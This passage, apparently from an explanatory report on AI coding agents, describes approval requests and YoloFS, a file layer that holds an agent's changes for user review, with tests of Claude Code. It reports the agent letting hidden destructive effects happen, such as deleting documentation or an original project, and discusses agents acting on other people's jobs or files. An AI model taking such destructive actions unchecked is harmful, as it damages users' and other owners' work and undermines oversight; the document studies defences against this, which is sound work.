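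A request for approval also has to give the user enough information to decide. In 31 reports it didn't, for instance because it showed a command but not which files the command would change. "May I run this command?" would not help Omar much. He needs to know that Grace submitted the job, so the agent could ask, "Job 4471 is the closest match, but Grace submitted it. Did you mean night-run?" If the user doesn't know who owns something, the agent should leave it alone until somebody finds out.

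### Holding changes for review

Another approach is to let the agent work and have the user decide afterwards which changes to keep. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer of software between an agent and the computer's files. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the real file unchanged. The agent sees the changed version and can continue working. After each command, the agent gets a summary of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them.

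The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a program meant to format code also deleted the documentation. Claude Code ran each task with and without YoloFS, and nobody told it to look out for harm. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight.

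In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the changes because they looked like part of the job. One script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS was still holding those changes, so a user could have rejected them. The experiment didn't test whether real users would reject them, and a person might approve a long list of changes as readily as any other request. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to spot than it would be in a large project.

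On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS, which holds changes for review, and 98% without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. Most of the remaining questions concerned files outside the project. YoloFS hardly slowed the computer down, adding 3.5 seconds when it finally saved more than 100,000 files.

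The greater limitation is that YoloFS can hold for review only changes to files on the user's computer. It could have saved the project whose code an agent deleted, but it can't reverse an action on somebody else's system, such as cancelling a job on a cluster or deleting a branch from a server. It also can't make an agent unread a secret, which is why it can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could offer similar protection, but cancelling a job would be harder to hold for review than deleting a file, because the job would have to keep running during the review.

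Review also leaves the decision to the person using the agent, who may not be the owner. If Nadia's agent deleted Carl's targets file from the shared folder, YoloFS would hold the deletion and show it to Nadia. She might approve it because she had finished with the file, and Carl would not find out until he next looked for it.
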